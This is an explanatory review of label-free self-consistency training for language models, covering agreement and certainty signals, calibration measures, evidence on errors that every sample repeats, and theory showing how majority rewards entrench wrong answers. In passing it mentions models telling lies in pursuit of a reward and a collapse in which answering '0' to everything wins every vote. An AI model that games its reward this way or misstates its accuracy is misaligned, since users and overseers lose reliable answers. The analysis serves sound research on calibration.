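# Training Language Models on Self-Consistency: Does It Make Them Confidently Wrong?

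## What the agreement signals measure and what calibration means

Self-consistency training is a family of label-free methods for improving a language model, whose reward uses no correct answers and no outside checker. The model answers the same question several times, a program compares the answers, and training makes the ones that agree more likely. Some variants skip the comparison and reward single answers to which the model assigned high probability.

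Rewarding a model when its own answers agree is attractive because it doesn't require labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that human supervision costs more as tasks get harder, and that reliable answer keys become hard to get once models reach expert level in a field. The worry is that answers can agree and still be wrong, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten earns the full reward.

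### Signals from several samples

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. A sample, often called a "rollout" in papers, is one complete answer, including the reasoning.

Suppose we ask a model ten times, "In which year did France and Spain sign the Treaty of the Pyrenees?" Seven samples give 1648, two give 1659 and one gives 1713. The majority answer is 1648, and its agreement rate is 7/10. (The most frequent answer is called the "majority" answer even when fewer than half of the samples give it.) Finding the majority answer and its agreement rate requires only a program that can tell whether two final answers match, which is easy for dates and most mathematics.

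It's harder for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their procedure samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment makes that judgement. The semantic entropy is then the ordinary entropy of the distribution over clusters:

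$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

In their illustration, a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because the first two answers now mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9.

The cluster probabilities can come from the model's token probabilities or simply from counting. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting works about as well. For the treaty question, with clusters of 7, 2 and 1, it gives

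$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats,}$$

a nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0 and ten different ones 2.30. With so few draws the estimate is noisy, and Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, built a Bayesian estimator largely to get more out of each sample.

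Embedding spread measures how far apart the answers are as vectors, without clustering them. An encoder turns each answer into a vector of length one, with similar meanings pointing in similar directions. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes about the simplest version, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Another version takes the average squared distance from the mean vector. If the three treaty answers pointed in perpendicular directions, this would be 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, prefer a sum of unsquared distances, because the squared version reaches its maximum of 1 whenever opposed clusters cancel out, however they are arranged. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, measure the volume of the box that the vectors span, which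 shrinks towards zero as they line up.

Spread is less sensitive than clustering to small differences between answers. In the 2024 paper, the entailment test put two answers in separate clusters when the only difference was that the second added "in the body", although their cosine similarity was 0.974. Spread probably also misses some real contradictions. Two sentences that differ only in the year they name may have a high cosine similarity too, and their spread would then be low even though they contradict each other.

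### Signals from a single answer

Other signals need just one sample, plus access to the model's probabilities. The plainest is the average log-probability of the tokens it actually drew. Token entropy looks at the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that lost, and averages over the answer. Self-certainty also uses the whole distribution, but measures its distance from a uniform one:

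$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

where *U* gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability, *n* is the length of the answer and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, devised it for picking the best of several finished answers. A method named Intuitor later used it as a training reward.

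For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, entropy is 0.94 and self-certainty is 0.43. If the leading token's probability rises to 0.97 and the others fall to 0.01 each, entropy falls to 0.17 and self-certainty rises to 2.08. Entropy can't go below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

Signals like these mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. A model choosing between "therefore" and "so" has high entropy at that token, but may have little uncertainty about the answer. Every token in a sample can also look near-certain, while the next sample starts with a different step and reaches another answer that looks just as certain. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating either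 token entropy or sequence probability as the probability of being correct.

### Flagging answers versus training on the flag

Researchers built semantic entropy and the spread measures as detectors. If the sampled answers to a question vary widely, the system warns the user or declines to answer, without changing the model. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model would say KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance after learning a common misconception. Li and colleagues also exclude confident hallucinations from their scope.

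The treaty question falls in that gap. France and Spain signed their treaty in 1659, but a model that confuses it with the Peace of Westphalia, signed in 1648, will repeatedly answer 1648. If all ten samples gave that date, the answer would be a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer repeated across most or all samples, and every signal described so far would class it as safe.

When the signal is used as a detector, this leads to a missed warning, and the same warning will be missed next time. When the signal is used as a reward, training changes the model until the signal is high. Settling on 1648 gets the same reward as settling on 1659. Agreement may well go along with correctness before training, as it does on many question sets, but the reward does nothing to preserve that relationship. Yang and colleagues say that optimising rewards based on the model's own confidence can make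 them "increasingly detached from correctness".

Drawing more samples doesn't get around this, because a larger vote only measures more accurately which answer the model prefers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a question with two possible answers, where the model gives the right one with probability ρ. The chance that a vote over *m* samples differs from the model's own long-run majority is at most exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²). With ρ = 0.4 and *m* = 256, the long-run majority is wrong and this upper limit is about 0.6%, so the vote returns the wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

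### How a reward becomes an update

Most work in this area uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sample against the others for the same question. The trainer draws a group of samples and computes a reward for each. A sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the tokens of above-average samples more likely and those of below-average samples less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes to the model in one update, and there is often a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

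*SpeCal* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which training uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label, treating it as if it were correct. The majority reward is 1 for each sample that matches this answer and 0 for the rest. For the treaty question, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the seven samples that answered 1648 each get an advantage of +0.65. The two correct samples and the one that answered 1713 each get −1.53. Once all ten samples agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question. A certainty reward, computed from token probabilities, can still train the model at that point, because samples with the same final answer still differ in how probable their tokens were.

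Some methods use a graded reward. EMPO, one of those in He and colleagues' catalogue, rewards each sample with the fraction of samples in its meaning cluster, here 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1, which extends majority voting to free text. In this example, it still pushes the model in the same direction.

The idea of training a model on its own confidence predates language models. In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio trained classifiers to have low entropy on unlabelled data, and pseudo-labelling, from 2013, trained networks on their own confident predictions. The reasoning, as He and colleagues recount it, was that the boundary between two classes should run where data points are sparse. Both techniques belonged to semi-supervised learning, which keeps some true labels as an anchor that label-free training lacks. For language models, the direct precursor is self-consistency decoding, which Wang and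 colleagues introduced in 2022. It samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common answer. This changes which answer the user sees but not the model's weights. In 2025, TTRL used the same vote as a reward to train the model.

### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Suppose that, at the end of one sample, the model gives the tokens of "1648" a probability of 0.98. The agreement rate for 1648 is 0.7. Asked how sure it is, the model writes "95%". Papers call each of these numbers confidence. The first is a token probability and the last is stated confidence, and the three can move separately. (Usage varies further: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count hedging and refusals as a kind of confidence too.)

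In a pre-registered comparison, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that different confidence signals were only loosely related in five small Qwen2.5 models answering factual and mathematical questions. Raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with sampling agreement and with signals read from the models' internal states. It was also inconsistent across three ways of asking for it, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.25. Which kind of signal works best is unsettled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces part of the conflict between earlier studies to how each set up its comparison.

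Self-consistency training is designed to raise the agreement rate, so a higher rate after training is not evidence that the model knows more. Rewarding the majority answer also tends to raise the token probabilities of the samples that gave it. The reward does not depend on the confidence the model states in its output, so how stated confidence changes has to be measured.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

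Pass@1, or accuracy on one sample, is the chance that a single random sample is right. For the treaty question it is 0.2. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. For independent samples with success probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, pass@10 is 0.89, so this question has a low pass@1, a high pass@10 and a wrong majority answer. If training moves all the probability onto 1648, both scores drop to zero. If the seven majority samples had given 1659 instead, moving all the probability onto that answer would have raised pass@1 from 0.7 to 1. Shifting probability onto answers that were already the most likely is called sharpening.

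Calibration is about whether confidence matches the frequency of being right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies Pr(right | confidence = *c*) = *c*, in the form that Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, give: of the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

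$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for telling which answers to doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that reports 0.7 confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

That ability is discrimination, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Only the order matters, so a model whose confidence is uniformly too high can still have an excellent AUROC. Rescaling with a modest set of labelled answers can fix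 that kind of overconfidence, but it can't restore a lost ordering.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, on 842 questions for which all their signals were available, stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for sampling agreement. It got there by staying close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement separated right from wrong about twice as well, on a measure called resolution, and had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Anyone looking only at ECE would have picked the less informative signal.

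The measures can diverge during training, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we treat the agreement rate of each majority answer as the model's confidence in it. On five questions, the agreement rate is 0.9 and three of the majority answers are correct. On the other five, the rate is 0.5 and two are correct.

| | Accuracy of majority answer | Mean agreement rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
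|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| All samples repeat the old majority answers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As above, but two wrong majorities have become right | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, accuracy has risen by 20 points, but calibration is worse than at the start. The agreement rate no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has a confidence of 1. Reporting only accuracy would make the training look like a success.

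Calibration figures are scarcer than accuracy figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

Whether self-consistency training makes models more truthful is therefore too vague a question to test. Researchers can test which of accuracy, agreement, calibration and discrimination the training changes, and in which direction. For calibration and discrimination, they also have to specify which kind of confidence they measured.

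## How often repeated answers are wrong before any training

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself makes sense only if the answers it repeats are already more likely to be correct. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on detecting errors. Researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured how much they varied, and checked whether the model was wrong more often when its answers varied more. The models in these studies had not been trained on agreement signals, though many had been through ordinary instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

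### How well variation detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, sampling ten answers per question. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model has to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which supplies a passage to read. On TriviaQA, the largest model tested (30 billion parameters) gave 1.9 distinct answers on average when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the distinct answers.

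The follow-up in *Nature* covered six chat models and five question sets, from biomedicine to primary-school arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues graded one answer per question, sampled at a low temperature (which reduces randomness), and computed semantic entropy from ten further samples. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.69 for both entropy over exact wordings and a classifier based on the model's internal states. It was 0.70 for P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is true.

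Farquhar and colleagues' method is not meant to catch learned misconceptions, lies told in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. The AUROC figures count those mistakes too, so the paper treats them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. It also argues that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because the classifier could in principle spot any kind of mistake and still did worse than semantic entropy, which suggests that the errors only the classifier could catch were too few to matter. This argument seems weak, since the classifier was a logistic regression with only 400 training examples per question set.

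The score drops a lot on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 there for semantic entropy computed from five samples per question. Wrong answers had a mean entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060, so the model hardly varied its answers in either case.

Embedding measures also can't flag an error that all the samples share. This limits both direct measures of embedding spread and embedding-based versions of semantic entropy. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one such version, which replaces the entailment test with a comparison of vectors and puts two answers in one cluster if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.75.

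### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They took the model's greedy answer (produced by always picking the likeliest token) and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded the answers, and its grades differed from a human's on one answer out of 300.

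In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models (1 to 72 billion parameters) on TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science questions), inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. The count depends on the temperature, and at a higher setting some of these errors would probably become inconsistent.

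To test how well detectors catch each kind of error, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, with equal numbers of wrong answers. One set contained only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. The table gives AUROC, averaged over four models and both question sets. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal states.

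| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy performs badly on these errors almost by definition. They are in the test set because their samples all agreed, while the samples for some right answers vary a little, so we should expect a score slightly below chance. The token probability result is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. Token probability scores only 0.56, so a certainty reward computed from it would barely distinguish a self-consistent error from a right answer.

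Probes hold up better, so the internal states seem to contain some information about correctness that the sampled answers don't. Adding a second model helps further. The second model processes the first model's answer, another probe scores the second model's internal states, and the detector takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models often make different repeated errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little, raising AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845 in one test, while a 70-billion-parameter model from another family raised it to 0.879. Training the probes requires labelled answers, which self-consistency training is meant to avoid.

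### Accuracy by size of the majority

The most important measure for training is how often the majority answer is right at each level of agreement. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) plotted this in *RESTRAIN* for two base models on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 64 samples per problem. Larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy fell sharply when the majority was small. Majority accuracy was also far below pass@64, so on many problems the right answer was among the samples but was not the most common one.

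*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gives exact figures for 4,857 votes on legal, medical, scientific and logical questions. The votes appear to pool answers from several models, so they don't purely measure a single model's agreement with itself. The margin is the top answer's vote share minus the runner-up's.

| Margin | Share of votes | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5.3% | 40.9% |
| Below 0.25 | 13.6% | 49.6% |
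| 0.25 to 0.5 | 16.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 40.2% | 74.3% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the margin, which supports the assumption behind the training, but one in eight unanimous answers is wrong. Because large margins are so common, keeping only questions with a margin of at least 0.5 would still leave about 43% of the wrong majority answers as pseudo-labels.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports much higher error rates. 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. One of the two question sets, GPQA Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions with four options. On these questions, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement rate of at least 80% in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement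 cases, though its overall accuracy was about the same. Across all models, prompts and question sets, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

The 48% calls for some caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which model versions they used. Most of the prompts also didn't ask for reasoning, and asking for it cut the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Still, when Ding reran 48 of the questions with fixed model versions, GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), with identical accuracy. In a smaller check on Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 was also more self-consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

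In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that among models with similar benchmark knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes. But consistency there meant applying a concept the same way across related prompts, and it didn't predict which concepts an individual model would get wrong.

Agreement among repeated answers appears to be a better sign of correctness in mathematics. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight samples per problem from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on and off. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other sets, two of them multiple-choice. In both cases the score was slightly lower with reasoning on.

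With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. But two wrong answers to the same problem became more likely to match in all ten comparisons (on MATH-500, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model). This resembles Tan and colleagues' finding on model size, that a stronger model makes fewer errors but a larger share of them would win a vote. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a result that would also be consistent with this. Voting over five samples made no meaningful difference to eight reasoning models on the American law-school admission test, although the best of them made so few errors that voting had little to correct.

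Althoubi's data give less support to certainty rewards. Entropy over the eight final answers averaged an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model. The AUROC for entropy over the answer's tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within one model, depending on the question set, so on some sets more certain answers were more likely to be wrong.

### Why samples share an error

Samples are drawn independently, but they come from the same model and prompt, so a flaw in either affects them all. Tan and colleagues leave the causes of self-consistent errors open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. The low entropy on TruthfulQA fits the first explanation, since a model will tend to repeat a false belief in each sample if that belief is common in its training text.

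Models trained on similar text should then share some of their errors. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance. The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues report is not directly comparable, because it covers every question on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those the second got right. Their questions also took free-text answers, while Ding's had only three wrong options.

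A reasoning error can also make a model repeat a wrong answer. Suppose a model has to find the average speed of a car that drives somewhere at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h, but a model that habitually averages the two speeds will answer 45 on every sample, even if it words each explanation differently.

Sometimes the fault lies in the question or its answer key. Four models all missed the same six of 46 GPQA questions in Ding's comparison, and on one of these every model chose D where the key had B. Some of the 48% may therefore be errors in the key. The order of the options matters too. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and its majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 35% of them. Part of the agreement was apparently agreement on a letter. (With so few questions,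 the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain.)

The wording around a question can also produce a confident error on a question the model otherwise answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly over repeated samples, then asked them again after a short preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Of the wrong answers that resulted, between 10% and 40% were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether certainty was measured by token probability or semantic entropy. These high-certainty errors overlapped between two different preambles far more than chance would predict, so they weren't random noise. *HACK* (2025) also found this kind of error in instruction-tuned and larger models.

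### From detecting errors to rewarding agreement

A high AUROC is weaker support for an agreement reward than it seems, because AUROC compares different questions. It means the model is more likely to be right on a question with 90% agreement than on one with 30%. The majority reward compares samples of the same question, and it rewards the majority answer in both cases unless the method drops or down-weights the low-agreement question. The accuracy of the majority answer is therefore a better guide to whether the reward is reliable, and on tied votes that accuracy was 41%.

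That accuracy describes the model only before training, and it may not hold once training rewards agreement. Even ordinary training seems able to change how certainty relates to correctness. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Instruction tuning doesn't reward agreement as such, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning raised the certainty of the errors.

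## What an agreement reward does in theory

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question on 40% of its samples, the right answer on 35%, and other wrong answers on the remaining 25%. The majority reward then rewards the most common answer, which is wrong. Some short algebra shows how far and how quickly training moves the model as a result.

### The effect of one update

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

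$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model's distribution over samples, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

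He and colleagues apply this to the majority reward, with the current model as the reference in each round. The reward is 1 or 0, so a full update multiplies the probability of each majority sample by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then normalises. If the majority answer has probability *p* before the update and *p′* after it,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. For the question above, this gives:

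| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. The right answer shrinks at the same rate as the other losing answers, and it would have grown as fast as the leading answer if it had started with the 40%.

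The vote also discards the size of the winning answer's lead. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that the voted reward carries no more information about correctness than the samples do. This is a weak result because it holds for any label computed from the samples.

The updates compound only because the reference moves along with the model. If the reference stayed at the original model, the best distribution would remain the one in the second row, with the wrong answer at 64%. But a fixed reference limits the damage only if β is large. With β = 0.1, the wrong answer would still reach 99.99%. By default, He et al. train without a penalty. A full update would then put all the probability on the majority answer at once, and this happens more slowly in practice only because gradient steps are small.

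### Does the majority answer always take over?

He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update makes progress. In the limit, the model always gives the same final answer, but its reasoning can still vary because the samples that reach that answer keep their original proportions relative to each other.

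The theorem's main statement requires only that each update make "progress" by raising the majority's probability, which does not guarantee that the probability approaches 1. For example, it could go from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, with each gain half the size of the last, and never pass 60%. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full-update optimum. This rules out gains that shrink in this way, so the probability converges to 1.

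The theorem's rate of convergence, e^(−1/β), also assumes full updates and applies only near the end of training. In the table above, the total probability of all other answers is multiplied by 0.59 in the first update, 0.47 in the second and 0.41 in the third, and this factor approaches 0.37. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance, the factor near the end would be about 0.94, so training would reach the same outcome more slowly.

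The assumption of a stable majority is harder to defend. He and colleagues tested it on four competition problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed. It started with only 7% to 15% of the samples, gained share at each of the first ten steps, and had more than 98% by step 50. But a vote over 1,024 samples is much more reliable than one over eight, which is their default.

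In a small group, the model's second most likely answer will sometimes win the vote. *PowerFlow* (2026) therefore analyses the expected reward, averaged over all the groups the model might draw. With groups of two and random tie-breaking, an answer with probability *p* wins the vote with probability *p*² + ½ · 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, so the most likely answer still has the highest expected reward. The paper proves that the model converges to a single answer for any group size of two or more, again with the current model as the reference. This result describes training on average, but an individual run may get a few unlucky votes early on.

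Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often such luck decides the outcome. They treat training as a race between the two leading answers. If the updates are small and each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

$$\Pr\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where *Y* is a standard normal variable, ζ₀ is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the effective step size and σ̄ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one simulated case with ten options, two close leaders and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, because the noise of many votes averages out before any one of them has much effect.

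In a real network the answers share parameters, so lowering one trailing answer can also move the two leaders by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, and the formula above fitted the outcomes only if they inflated the step size 12- to 40-fold. A simulation that included these effects between answers, measured before training, predicted the winners much better than the formula did. When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing.

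So on questions like these, which were still open at the start, the leading answer is overtaken fairly often, although the theorem predicts a stable majority. This doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because a wrong answer can overtake a right one by chance, as well as the reverse. The lead also soon stops changing. In the sets that Hwang and colleagues kept training, there were 1,792 cases where a letter had reached 95%, and it was never overtaken.

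### When questions pull each other along

The theorem treats each question separately, but a change made for one question can affect all the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026; not the Ding who tested GPT-4.1) models what happens when many questions share a direction in the model's parameters, such as a general preference for one answer.

The model starts from a single question with two possible answers and groups of three samples. The average push on an answer with probability *p* is then proportional to

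$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, so whichever answer is ahead tends to pull further ahead. It is strongest at about 79% and weakens after that. Below that point, a small nudge towards one answer makes the next push in that direction larger. Once a question has settled on an answer, the same nudge has little effect.

With *N* questions, each question's own parameters receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared direction collects the signal from all of them. More questions therefore mean that each one takes longer to settle, which leaves more time for a shared bias to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions:

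$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^{\star}/F(a)]}$$

Here δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, λ is how strongly each question responds to the shared direction, *F*(*a*) is the push at the initial confidence, and *F*\* is the maximum push. For example, if the questions start at 62% agreement, with δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.3, the critical number is about 100. Halving λ raises it to about 400. Above the critical number, every question ends up with the same answer, including questions whose majority answer was right at the start.

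Such a model would still earn a perfect score. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering "0" to every mathematics problem wins every majority vote. Ding also trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) and found that removing the shared direction prevented this kind of collapse, while restoring the direction caused it. Predictions made from the network's initial state were less successful and underestimated how often it collapsed. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence for a mechanism than for predicting how many questions are safe.

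### Rewards based on token probabilities

A certainty reward scores whole samples instead of final answers, which changes the update. If the reward is the average log-probability of a sample's tokens, and all samples have the same length *L*, a full update raises each sample's probability to the power 1 + 1/(β*L*) and normalises.

A model might choose among three one-token answers, giving one wrong answer a probability of 40%, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. With β = 1, each update squares the probabilities before normalising. Over three updates, the leading wrong answer rises from 40% to 46%, 58% and then 73%. The right answer goes from 35% to 36%, 34% and then 25%. It gains slightly at first because the third answer loses probability to both of the others. The final result is the same as under the majority reward, but takes longer to reach when the top two answers are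 close.

EMPO's graded reward also separates answers slowly at first. With β = 1, the first full update multiplies the ratio of a 40% answer's probability to a 35% answer's by only e^0.05, or about 1.05, compared with 2.72 for the majority reward.

He and colleagues extend their argument to rewards of this kind. If a more probable sample always gets a higher reward, each update widens the probability gap between the most probable sample and the others, which preserves or increases the difference in reward. They give a proof sketch, which assumes that actual gradient steps move the probabilities in the direction of the full update.

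He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover self-certainty. Self-certainty depends on how peaked the distribution is at each step, and a sample can contain an unlikely token drawn from a very peaked distribution, so a more probable sample doesn't always get a higher reward. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model, since it rewards peaked distributions, but they don't prove it. They say their argument does cover token entropy, although the same objection seems to apply, because token entropy doesn't depend on which token the model drew either.

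Certainty rewards can also favour a different answer than the majority reward does. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, in a hundred equally likely wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. The majority reward would favour the right answer. But each wording of the right answer has a probability of only 0.6%, compared with 40% for the wrong answer, so if all samples are the same length, a reward for sequence probability would move the model towards the wrong answer.

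### Accuracy and overconfidence rise together

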